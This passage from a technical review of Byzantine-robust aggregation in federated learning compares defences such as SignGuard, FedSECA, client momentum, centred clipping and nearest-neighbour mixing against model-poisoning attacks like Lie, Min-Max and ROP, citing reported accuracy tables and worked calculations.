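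Xu and colleagues state that their sign analysis also applies to Min-Max and Min-Sum, but this depends on the direction the attacker chooses. They tested both attacks with the inverse standard deviation, which pushes every coordinate down as the Lie attack does. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's framework also lets an attacker push against the honest gradient. If the gradient's signs are balanced, the false update's signs are balanced too. In the equal-distance model, ten clients using this direction would pass plain SignGuard, and training would stall once the gradient was about a fifth as long as the noise.

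An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs updates to pass it. Xu and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, which is a serious gap in the evidence because their threat model already gives the attacker every honest gradient. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes an attack in which malicious clients alter both the signs and the sizes of the values in their updates so that a sign-based filter is less likely to detect them.

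### Later tests of SignGuard

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging results on CIFAR-10. Their attack, BAPerturb, starts from gradients near the edge of what a defence accepts and keeps a similar direction from round to round. The attacker then flips some positive and some negative signs. Flipping equal numbers of each would leave SignGuard's counts unchanged, although Zhao and colleagues do not say that they did this.

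They simulated 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, and the server sampled 10% of the clients in each of 2,000 rounds. They say only that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with SignGuard, calculated from their error rates. FedPerturb is an earlier attack that alters a small number of selected parameters.

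| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 95.5% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| ByzMean | 95.6% | 88.0% | 86.5% |
| Min-Sum | 95.6% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Min-Max | 95.7% | 87.3% | 10.7% |
| FedPerturb | 99.1% | 69.2% | 87.2% |
| BAPerturb | 92.1% | 82.8% | 20.7% |

SignGuard again resisted the Lie and ByzMean attacks, which supports the original results with many more clients. On CIFAR-10, several other rules failed under both attacks. But BAPerturb reduced SignGuard's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20.7%, while FLAME, the filter against backdoors, kept 82.1%.

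The collapse under Min-Max is surprising because Xu and colleagues measured 92.6% under that attack and because Min-Sum did almost no harm here. A different attack direction could explain the conflict with the earlier result, but not the gap between Min-Max and Min-Sum, which usually allow shifts of similar size. When Mouri and colleagues tested SignGuard on MNIST, Min-Max also harmed it, though much less than their own attack, XFED, did.

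*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared SignGuard with other rules on three non-IID datasets with 30 clients. No rule was best against every attack. Under sign flipping, SignGuard did not reliably do better than Krum, which is consistent with the original measurements, where 39% of reversed updates passed the filter. Yue and colleagues also found that one clustering defence withstood two attacks separately but failed when half of the attackers used one and half used the other. They did not report this failure for SignGuard, but the result suggests that tests in which all attackers send the same vector can overstate the robustness of a clustering-based rule.

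They therefore proposed that the server run several existing rules in each round. If the server has a small test set (100 examples in their experiments), it applies the result with the lowest loss on that set. This avoided the worst failures of the individual rules, but a round of aggregation on CIFAR-10 took 1.33 seconds, compared with 0.30 for Krum. They then designed TrapSetter, an attack on the combination. It searches near the expected next model for one that classifies badly and steers the average towards it. Against the combination with a test set, TrapSetter did 5 to 15 percentage points more harm than earlier attacks when 30% to 50% of the clients were Byzantine.

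On non-IID data, Xu, Zhang and Hu found SignGuard clearly more accurate than DnC and SparseFed, but less stable than their own rule, LASA, as the attacker fraction changed. LASA checks each layer separately, so a change confined to one layer is not diluted in a count over the whole model.

### Voting on each sign: FedSECA

SignGuard reduces the signs of an update to three shares and loses the information about which coordinates are positive. FedSECA, the rule of Benjamin and colleagues, compares signs coordinate by coordinate. For two updates with $d$ coordinates, it computes the sign concordance

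$$\omega(g_1, g_2) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \text{sgn}(g_1^j)\,\text{sgn}(g_2^j)$$

which is 1 if all signs agree and −1 if all differ. A client's rating is the share of clients with which its concordance is positive minus the share with which it is negative, or zero if that difference is negative. The clients then vote on the sign of each coordinate, with their ratings as weights.

Before averaging, the server caps the length of each update at the median length and the size of each value at the median size. It also keeps only the largest 10% of each client's values. In each coordinate, it averages the remaining values that have the winning sign. It can also mix in the result of the previous round.

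Benjamin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data with five clients, two of them Byzantine. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy while accounting for uneven classes. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Rule | No attack | Lie | Inner product manipulation | Fang | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Krum | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
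| RFA | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| FedSECA | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Of the 12 rules compared on CIFAR-10, all except FedSECA failed badly under at least one attack. SignGuard was not among the 12, so these results do not show which of the two is better. The test also had two attackers among five clients, while Krum's condition $2m + 2 < n$ allows only one. With two attackers, Krum scores each update by its distance to a single neighbour, so two nearly identical false updates always get the best scores. The Lie attack used a shift of about one standard deviation, more than twice what its formula gives for these numbers, because the formula's value did little harm with so few clients.

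The defence against the Lie attack came from keeping only the largest values, not from the ratings. When Benjamin and colleagues removed that step, the score under the Lie attack fell to 0.02. When they instead gave every client the same rating, it stayed at 0.72, though the score under inner product manipulation fell from 0.82 to 0.02. They explain that the Lie attack makes small changes, so discarding small values removes most of them.

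The numerical example from the start of this section shows why the ratings fail. With $z = 0.3$, the concordance between the Lie update and an honest one would be about 0.04, and between two honest updates about 0.02. The Lie update is mostly negative, but it has the right sign where the gradient is strong, and in the other coordinates its agreements and disagreements with an honest update cancel out. It therefore agrees with honest clients slightly more than they agree with each other. SignGuard's cruder count ignores agreement and catches the Lie update by its surplus of negative signs.

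FedSECA has two drawbacks. On FedISIC, a set of skin images from several hospitals, it scored 0.51 without an attack, compared with 0.77 for plain averaging, possibly because it discards small values that help distinguish similar classes. It also compares every pair of clients, so its running time grows with the square of their number. One aggregation with 64 clients took 456 seconds on a CPU, compared with 12 seconds for RFA, and with 256 clients it took more than two hours. Benjamin and colleagues therefore intend it for groups of fewer than 100 institutions, not for thousands of phones.

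## Client momentum and mixing: reducing the spread the attack hides in

SignGuard and FedSECA try to recognise false updates. Other defences make the honest updates more alike, so a false update must stay closer to them to go unnoticed. Because the Lie shift is measured in standard deviations, halving the honest spread halves the shift. Client momentum reduces the spread by averaging each client's gradients over time, while bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing average updates from different clients.

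### Client momentum

With client momentum, each honest client $k$ sends a running average $u_k$ of its gradients instead of the latest gradient:

$$u_k^t = \beta\,u_k^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_k^t$$

The coefficient $\beta$, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the running average settles at

$$(1-\beta)^2(1 + \beta^2 + \beta^4 + \dots) = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

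times that of a single gradient. With $\beta = 0.9$, the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{0.1/1.9}$, or about 23% of its former value, and with $\beta = 0.99$ it falls to 7%.

Averaging preserves the part of the gradients that honest clients have in common. With IID data, all honest clients compute gradients at the same sequence of models, so their running averages share a mean, which is a slightly outdated version of the true gradient. In the earlier example with 50 clients, a Lie shift of $0.25\sigma$ added up to $25\sigma$ over 100 rounds. With $\beta = 0.9$ it adds up to about $5.7\sigma$, while the accumulated random error stays near $1.6\sigma$. In the single-parameter example with a quadratic loss, the parameter settles 4.4 times closer to its best value, and the excess loss is 19 times smaller. These figures, like those below that use the earlier models, are illustrative calculations.

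Momentum of 0.9 reduces noise as much as using a batch 19 times as large, and momentum of 0.99 is equivalent to a batch 199 times as large. In the running example, Krum's original guarantee needed batches nearly 400 times as large, so even momentum of 0.99 would not meet its condition.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault found that momentum at the clients makes existing aggregation rules more robust, but that momentum at the server does not serve the same purpose, as Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*. Server momentum averages the outputs of the aggregation rule, so the rule still receives updates with the full spread. The Lie shift points the same way every round, so averaging the outputs does not cancel it.

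### Why the defence needs memory

Karimireddy and colleagues proved their lower bound for rules without memory by comparing two training problems. In the first, every client is honest, but each gradient has a small chance of containing a large extra term, which contributes to the true average. In the second, honest gradients never contain this term, but Byzantine clients send it equally often. The server receives the same collection of vectors in both problems, although the best models differ. It can tell the problems apart only by tracking which client sent each vector, because the large terms come from all clients in turn in the first problem and from the same few clients in the second.

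This argument also shows why the Byzantine clients must stay the same throughout training. If the attacker could control a different set of clients in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Client momentum provides the necessary memory even if the server keeps no records, because each client stores a running average of its own past gradients.

Özfatura and colleagues tested the role of accumulation in the Lie attack. On CIFAR-10, the shifts in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 with $\beta = 0.9$. Reversing the shift every second round, without changing its size, let training with a trimmed mean converge normally. This is strong evidence that the harm comes from repeating the shift in one direction.

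Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that client momentum can remove the remaining error when the data are IID. Let $\rho^2$ bound the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and let $\delta$ be the attacker fraction. If the rule's expected squared error is at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$ for some constant $c$, the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

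which shrinks towards zero as training continues. The theorem requires $\beta$ to approach 1 as the planned training gets longer. With a fixed coefficient, the bound keeps a term proportional to $1-\beta$. Krum does not meet the condition on the rule's error, because it returns a single client's update even when $\delta$ is zero and the condition demands the exact average.

In the experiments, 25 clients trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Without momentum, all the robust rules lost considerable accuracy under the Lie attack, and momentum generally helped. The number of attackers is uncertain because the main text gives five, while the appendix gives eleven and a shift of $1.06\sigma$. The Lie formula gives about that value for eleven attackers, but only $0.25\sigma$ for five.

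### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a new rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point $v$, normally its own output from the previous round, and limits how far each client can pull it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$. Suppose $v = 1.0$, $\tau = 0.5$ and five clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and −8.8. The last client's value differs from $v$ by −9.8, which the server clips to −0.5. The five differences then add up to −0.7, and the result is 1.0 − 0.7/5 = 0.86. The server can repeat the step, but one repetition per round is usually enough. Because each step is an average, the rule can also work with secure aggregation.

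The proven bound covers attacker fractions up to 10%, and its constant of 4,000 is too large for the bound to predict performance. Clipping does little against a Lie update, which is closer to the honest mean than most honest updates are. Momentum should therefore provide most of the protection against this attack, and the measurements below support that expectation.

### An attack on the reference point

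A typical attacker starts from the honest clients' current mean and adds a shift. Centred clipping measures distances from the previous output, so when it shortens a false update, it shortens both the shift and the honest part of the update. Özfatura and colleagues realised that the attacker can also start from the previous output. An attacker who knows the learning rate can calculate that output from the change between two broadcast models.

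Their attack is called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP). The attacker

1. takes a weighted average of the previous output and the current honest mean, with 90% of the weight on the previous output;
2. takes a vector of ones and removes the part that lies along this average, which leaves a perpendicular direction;
3. scales the result to length 1 and adds it to the previous output.

The false update then differs from the reference point only by the attack itself. Clipping may shorten this difference but cannot change its direction, and the poisoned output becomes the next reference point. The attack worked almost as well when the first step put all the weight on the previous output, a version in which the attacker does not need to see any honest updates.

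The table shows accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 when five of the 25 clients are Byzantine, averaged over five runs. For comparison, with a single Lie attacker, for which the formula gives a shift of zero, accuracy was between 82% and 88% in all these settings.

| Rule | Lie, no momentum | Lie, $\beta$ = 0.9 | Lie, $\beta$ = 0.99 | ROP, no momentum | ROP, $\beta$ = 0.9 | ROP, $\beta$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
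| Centred clipping, $\tau$ = 1 | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| Centred clipping, $\tau$ = 0.1 | 40.7% | 72.2% | 80.1% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 64.8% |
| RFA | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |

Under every rule, momentum of 0.99 restored most of the accuracy lost to the Lie attack. Momentum of 0.9 did not improve RFA's average accuracy, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The ROP attack remained harmful at every level of momentum, probably because its size does not depend on the spread among honest clients.

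Suppose the server uses centred clipping, and momentum has brought all honest updates within $\tau$ of the reference point, so the server does not clip them. Five attackers each push the reference point by $\tau/25$ per round in a fixed direction, while the 20 honest clients pull it back in proportion to its displacement. These effects balance at a displacement of $5\tau/20 = 0.25\tau$, whatever the honest spread is. More momentum therefore does not reduce the displacement further, but a smaller $\tau$ does. This fits the results at $\beta = 0.99$, where accuracy under ROP was 16 points higher with $\tau = 0.1$ than with $\tau = 1$.

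Centred clipping with a small $\tau$ can fail even without an attack. On non-IID MNIST data, it did not learn with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.99$. Özfatura and colleagues say this contradicts the finding of Karimireddy and colleagues that the rule is stable for any $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1,000. But Karimireddy and colleagues ran that test without momentum, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

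Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centred clipping as a remedy. The server sorts the clients by similarity to the reference point and forms small groups that each mix similar and dissimilar clients. It then clips one group's average at a time and moves the reference point after each group, so attackers can't predict which point the server will use for them. Özfatura and colleagues claim complete robustness against ROP, but they did not test an attack designed for the new rule.

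### When clients' data differ

Momentum averages away noise that changes from round to round, but it cannot remove lasting differences between clients' data. If these differences account for half of the variance between honest gradients, momentum of 0.9 reduces the standard deviation only to 73% of its former value, and momentum of 0.99 to 71%.

Özfatura and colleagues measured RFA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\beta = 0.99$ and one or three Lie attackers among 25 clients. With IID data, accuracy was 86.3% with one attacker and 84.1% with three. With moderately non-IID data, it fell from 84.5% with one attacker to 41.8% with three.

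No defence can remove this problem entirely. Let $G^2$ bound the average squared distance between an honest client's true gradient and the mean of the honest clients' true gradients. *Fixing by Mixing* states a lower bound, adapted from earlier work, for any algorithm that has to handle every set of smooth losses within this limit. In the worst case, the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss stays at least of the order

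$$\frac{m}{n}\,G^2$$

however long training lasts. Unlike the error that SignGuard's theorem leaves with perfect filters, this one remains even if the aim is only to fit the honest clients' data.

A small example shows where such an error comes from. Suppose 40 of 50 clients send 0 for some parameter and ten send 1. If the ten are Byzantine, all honest clients sent 0, so the server should return 0. If ten of the clients sending 0 are Byzantine instead, the honest mean is 10/40 = 0.25. The server cannot tell these cases apart. If it returns 0, its squared error in the second case is 0.0625, a third of the honest variance of 0.1875. The robustness coefficient introduced in the section on Krum is the largest possible ratio of squared error to honest variance. The same argument shows that no rule can have a coefficient below $m/(n-2m)$, which is 1/3 here.

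### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi later proposed bucketing for non-IID data. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging the updates of two honest clients halves the variance, but one Byzantine client corrupts its group's average. If ten of 50 clients are Byzantine and the server groups clients in pairs, about nine of the 25 pairs contain at least one attacker, so the corrupted share of the rule's inputs rises from 20% to about 36%.

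Even with bucketing, Krum tends to select a group that contains a Lie update, because that group's average is closer to the mean than the average of an all-honest group. In the equal-distance model, the squared distance from the mean is $0.5D^2$ for the average of two honest updates, but only about $0.27D^2$ for the average of an honest update and a Lie update with $z = 0.3$.

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which groups updates by distance instead of at random. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-m$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages.

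This example uses the five honest gradients from the first Lie example, −1.4, −0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5, but with two Byzantine clients instead of four. The Lie formula gives $z \approx 0.25$, so both Byzantine clients send −0.16. With $n = 7$ and $m = 2$, each average covers five values.

| Update | The five nearest values | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 and −0.6 | −1.4, −0.6, −0.16, −0.16, 0.1 | −0.44 |
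| −0.16 (both) and 0.1 | −0.6, −0.16, −0.16, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 and 1.5 | −0.16, −0.16, 0.1, 0.9, 1.5 | 0.44 |

Before mixing, both the median and Krum return the false value, −0.16. After mixing, both return 0.02, which is much closer to the honest mean of 0.1. The standard deviation of the honest clients' values falls from 1.03 to 0.39. However, each average still contains both false values, and the mean of the honest clients' values falls from 0.1 to about 0.

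In many dimensions the effect is similar. With 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and a shift of $0.3\sigma$, each average in the equal-distance model contains all ten Lie updates and 30 honest ones. Every mixed update is therefore shifted by $0.3\sigma \times 10/40 = 0.075\sigma$. Krum and the geometric median would then return roughly this shift, instead of $0.30\sigma$ and $0.26\sigma$ without mixing. Adding momentum of 0.9 would reduce it to about $0.017\sigma$, measured in the spread of the original gradients. Mixing makes Krum behave much like Multi-Krum, and both mixing and Multi-Krum do slightly worse here than a plain average of all 50 updates.

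Mixing requires an estimate of $m$, and the server has to compare every pair of updates. These comparisons take about as much computation as running Krum, and they rule out secure aggregation.

### What mixing guarantees and what it achieves

If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8m}{n-m}\,(\kappa+1)$$

For a small attacker fraction, this coefficient is proportional to $m/n$, the best possible order. Krum's own coefficient never falls below a constant, however few attackers there are. When clients also use momentum, the expected squared gradient is bounded by a term proportional to $\kappa G^2$ plus terms that vanish as training continues. Momentum reduces the noise, and mixing lowers the constant in front of $G^2$.

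Mixing provably improves the bound for Krum only when few clients are Byzantine. With one Byzantine client out of 50, it lowers the bound from 6.1 to about 1.2. When 10% of clients are Byzantine, the bounds with and without mixing are about equal, and at 20% they are 18 and 8, respectively. The theorem therefore does not show a benefit at the attacker fractions that most experiments use, although a larger upper bound does not mean that mixing makes Krum worse.

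The hardest MNIST test had 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, with very unequal label mixes and momentum of 0.9. The Lie attacker adjusted the size of its shift in each round to do the most damage. The other four attacks were inner product manipulation, sign flipping, label flipping and mimicry, in which the attackers copy an honest client. The table shows the best accuracy during training, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

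| Rule | Lie: rule alone | Lie: bucketing | Lie: mixing | Worst of five attacks: rule alone | Worst: bucketing | Worst: mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 44.8% | 78.3% | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% | 39.8% | 81.3% | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 68.7% | 55.9% | 80.5% | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 55.9% | 79.0% | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

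Krum alone did no better than guessing under the Lie attack, although every honest client used momentum. This supports the argument that momentum cannot remove differences between clients' data. Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, but the geometric median resisted the Lie attack better without it, by 11 points. The calculation above does not predict this. It assumes that honest updates are equally far apart, which is not true when clients' label distributions are very unequal. The runs also varied, with standard deviations of 4 points without mixing and 9 with it.

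Bucketing lowered accuracy under the Lie attack for every rule except Krum. On CIFAR-10, with two attackers among 17 clients and moderately unequal data, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median with bucketing ended near 10% accuracy, while all the rules with mixing did much better.

### More recent additions to robust rules

*H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also adds a step to Krum or the geometric median, but the added step filters the updates instead of averaging them. The existing rule produces a reference vector. The server then picks a random segment of the coordinates and scores each client by how closely its values match the reference, with a penalty that depends on the segment's length. It keeps the clients with the best scores, repeats this for other segments and averages the updates that passed every time.

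The experiments used 50 clients, non-IID data and pretrained models, which were trained for only 100 rounds. The clients sent plain gradients, without momentum or mixing. The table gives the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the milder of two levels of label skew.

| Rule and attack | 20% Byzantine: rule alone | With H+ | 40% Byzantine: rule alone | With H+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, Lie | 66.8% | 68.1% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
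| Centred clipping, Lie | 28.7% | 68.3% | 26.9% | 66.6% |
| Krum, inner product manipulation | 37.1% | 68.3% | 12.1% | 68.8% |
| Geometric median, inner product manipulation | 13.0% | 67.7% | 12.5% | 67.5% |

The main comparison tests the Lie attack only with the median and centred clipping, so it does not show whether H+ protects Krum or the geometric median against small shifts. The result for Krum with 40% Byzantine clients is hard to reconcile with Zuo and colleagues' caveat that H+ brings no benefit when the underlying rule fails. Krum's accuracy without H+ was close to guessing, so its output would have been a poor reference, and the length penalty may have removed the false updates instead. H+ did withstand an attack whose updates match honest ones in length, but that test did not include Krum.

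González and colleagues' ByzFL library makes it easier to test such combinations under the same conditions. It includes Multi-Krum, the geometric median, centred clipping and other rules. Before applying a rule, the server can use bucketing, mixing or two kinds of clipping. One configuration file sets the clients, data, attacks and rules. In each round, the library's version of the Lie attack tries a range of shifts and sends the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest mean. In a published example with ten honest and two Byzantine clients and highly non-IID data, a trimmed mean with clipping and mixing performed well under this attack but worse under the other two tested.

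## Measured accuracy when a fifth of the clients attack

A shift in one round matters only through its effect on the finished model. In the SignGuard paper, Xu and colleagues measured this effect by training models with ten aggregation rules under eight attacks, each time with a fifth of the clients Byzantine. Their results can be used to check the shifts calculated in the earlier sections. But they designed both SignGuard and ByzMean, so their ranking of the rules needs support from other tests.

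### The SignGuard comparison

The main experiment had 50 clients with IID data, ten of them Byzantine, and each client sent one gradient per round. The Lie attackers used $z = 0.3$, slightly more than the 0.25 given by the formula that divides by $n-m$. Training lasted 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 60 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics. Xu and colleagues supplied the rival rules with the true attacker fraction, which a real server would not know and SignGuard does not need.

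The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The numbers in brackets are the predicted distances, in standard deviations, between each rule's output and the honest mean. They come from the simplified models in the earlier sections. GeoMed is the geometric median of the clients' gradients, which should match RFA when clients take a single local step.

| Rule | No attack | Lie | ByzMean | Min-Max |
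|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 55.9% (0.06) | 17.2% (0.30) | 23.8% (0.20) |
| Trimmed mean | 93.2% | 43.8% (0.10) | 30.1% (0.20) | 24.8% (0.31) |
| Median | 74.2% | 27.4% (0.2) | 23.5% (0.2) | 20.5% (0.3) |
| GeoMed | 65.6% | 23.6% (0.26) | 24.9% (0.26) | 50.4% (0.26) |
| Multi-Krum | 93.1% | 42.6% (0.08) | 50.4% (0.04) | 21.2% (0.25) |
| Bulyan | 92.8% | 74.5% (0.3) | 81.3% (0.2) | 29.9% |
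| DnC | 92.7% | 47.4% (0.06) | 36.6% | 52.9% (0) |
| SignGuard | 93.0% | 92.9% (0) | 92.5% (0) | 92.6% (0) |

These are the best accuracies reached at any point in training, so under ByzMean, a model trained with plain averaging never got above 17.2% in 160 epochs. SignGuard's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of training without an attack under all three attacks.

### Where the predicted shifts fit

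For the first five rules, the predictions for the Lie attack nearly match the order of measured accuracy. The plain average has the smallest predicted shift and kept the most accuracy, and the geometric median has the largest and kept the least. Only Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean are in the wrong order, and they are 1.2 points apart. The predictions for ByzMean are about as good. ByzMean ruined the plain average, and it did less harm than the Lie attack to Multi-Krum and Bulyan, as expected if these rules discard the balancing updates.

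The attacks only partly explain the low figures for the two medians. Without any attacker, the median was already 19 points less accurate than plain averaging, and GeoMed was 28 points less accurate. If honest gradients were normally distributed, the median of 50 values would be about as precise as the mean of 32 values, so using it should reduce accuracy very little. Many coordinates probably have skewed gradients instead, so the median differs from the mean in the same direction round after round. *FedSecurity* (2023), a benchmark of attacks and defences, also found that RFA reduces accuracy when every client is honest, and attributes the loss to replacing the average with a geometric median.

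The ranking under the Lie attack changes when each rule is compared with its own accuracy without an attack. Multi-Krum lost 51 points, the trimmed mean 49, the median 47, GeoMed 42 and the plain average 37. The plain average still did better than the other four, but GeoMed no longer looks like the most vulnerable rule. Its final accuracy was the lowest because its accuracy without an attack was already the lowest.

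### Where they do not fit

The predictions fail most clearly for Bulyan. Its predicted shift under the Lie attack is about $0.3\sigma$, as large as Krum's, yet it lost only 18 points of accuracy. Multi-Krum did worse than predicted. Its predicted shift under ByzMean is smaller than the plain average's under the Lie attack, but its accuracy was five points lower.

The prediction for DnC holds for the Lie attack but fails for Min-Max on CIFAR-10. With ten attackers, DnC should detect shifts above about $0.32\sigma$. The Lie attack's shift of $0.3\sigma$ is just below that threshold, and DnC did about as badly as plain averaging. Min-Max's shift of about $1\sigma$ should have been easy to detect, and DnC withstood it on the other three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 52.9%. Xu and colleagues describe DnC as unstable during training.

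The geometric median's result under Min-Max is also puzzling. The model predicts the same shift under all three attacks. GeoMed's accuracy was nearly the same under the Lie attack and ByzMean, but twice as high under Min-Max.

One possible explanation is that the GeoMed in this test used a shortcut found in some programs, returning the submitted update with the smallest sum of distances to the others instead of a new point between them. In the equal-distance model, this rule would select a false update if it was shifted by less than about $1.5\sigma$, and an honest one otherwise. It would adopt the Lie update in full, and ByzMean would have the same effect. It would reject a Min-Max update if that attack's limit, which depends on the most distant honest updates, allowed a shift beyond $1.5\sigma$.

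The shortcut would also explain the poor accuracy without an attack, since the server would train on one client's noisy gradient per round. It also fits GeoMed's scores under random noise, label flipping and sign flipping, which were between 67.8% and 70.8%, slightly higher than without an attack. Xu and colleagues do not describe how they computed GeoMed, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the GeoMed row is little evidence about RFA.

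Small shifts also harmed the geometric median in tests by Özfatura and colleagues and by Xu, Zhang and Hu, so the finding does not depend on this row.

### The other three datasets

The next table gives accuracy under the Lie attack on the easier tasks. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 99.2% on MNIST, 89.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 89.4% on AG-News.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | AG-News |
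|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.5% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.5% | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| Median | 74.4% | 45.1% | 32.4% |
| GeoMed | 34.4% | 10.0% | 31.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 90.0% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Bulyan | 98.9% | 88.6% | 85.5% |
| DnC | 99.1% | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| SignGuard | 99.2% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

The median and GeoMed did worse than plain averaging on every dataset, and the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and DnC did worse on all but MNIST. Only Bulyan and SignGuard did better than plain averaging on all four datasets. Baruch and colleagues also found that the Lie attack harms a plain average less than the rules meant to replace it, although they used a shift several times larger.

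Several results on Fashion-MNIST differ from the pattern on CIFAR-10. Bulyan lost only 0.2 points of accuracy under the Lie attack and 0.1 under ByzMean, but its accuracy fell to 59.7% under Min-Max and 43.6% under Min-Sum. The trimmed mean kept 62.7% accuracy under ByzMean, eight points more than under the Lie attack, although the calculation predicts that ByzMean shifts it twice as far. On the other three datasets, ByzMean reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy more than the Lie attack did, as predicted.

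GeoMed's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 10.0% under the Lie attack, which is no better than guessing, 40.5% under ByzMean and 73.8% under Min-Max. So it did worst against the attack whose false updates were closest to the honest mean. The table doesn't show how much results varied between repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

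### Non-IID data

Xu and colleagues also tested SignGuard-Sim, the variant that adds cosine similarity, on non-IID versions of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They divided a share $s$ of the training data evenly and at random among the clients, then sorted the rest by label, cut it into single-label pieces and gave each client two. They tested $s = 0.8$, 0.5 and 0.3. In the hardest setting, $s = 0.3$, 70% of a client's examples came from at most two classes, and the other 30% were drawn at random from all ten.

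SignGuard-Sim kept satisfactory accuracy under strong attacks in all three settings. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum failed under both the Lie attack and ByzMean. Bulyan did well on Fashion-MNIST but failed against the Lie attack on CIFAR-10, and DnC resisted few attacks other than sign flipping. The rules ranked in much the same order as with IID data.

This is good evidence for moderate label skew, but weaker evidence for clients that hold only one or two classes, because the shared 30% gives all clients something in common. The test did not include plain SignGuard, so it does not show how well sign counts work on non-IID data without the similarity measure.

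The older rules rank less consistently across tests. Zuo and colleagues tested three of them on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 20% of the clients sending Gaussian noise. With mild label skew, the median reached 68.3% accuracy, while Krum and the geometric median reached about 50%. In Xu and colleagues' IID test, however, the geometric median (GeoMed) withstood random noise slightly better than the median did.

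### The same test with another model

Shejwalkar's experiments with AlexNet, described in the section on Min-Max, are closely comparable because they also used CIFAR-10, IID data and 50 clients, 20% of them Byzantine. The table shows how many percentage points each rule's accuracy fell from its level without an attack.

| Rule | Lie, AlexNet | Lie, ResNet-18 | Min-Max, AlexNet | Min-Max, ResNet-18 |
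|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 22.8 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 68.3 |
| Median | 20.7 | 46.8 | 34.7 | 53.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.5 | 50.6 | 27.8 | 72.0 |
| Bulyan | 33.8 | 18.3 | 35.5 | 62.9 |
| DnC | 3.0 | 45.4 | 3.5 | 39.8 |

Under the Lie attack, Bulyan was the weakest of the five rules in one test and the strongest in the other. DnC, Shejwalkar's own defence, lost almost no accuracy in his test with AlexNet, but it lost 45 points when Xu and colleagues tested it as a competitor with ResNet-18. Most of the other losses were about twice as large with ResNet-18 as with AlexNet.

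Part of this difference arises because AlexNet reached only about 67% accuracy without an attack, so it had less to lose. But a lower starting point cannot explain why Bulyan and DnC changed places. In both tests, the Lie attack and Min-Max did serious harm to the trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum, but the best older defence was different in each.

### The FLPoison benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built their FLPoison benchmark to replace such isolated comparisons. It combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods and IID or non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. It trains LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every client takes part in every round. For the non-IID data, the researchers drew each client's label mix from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5.

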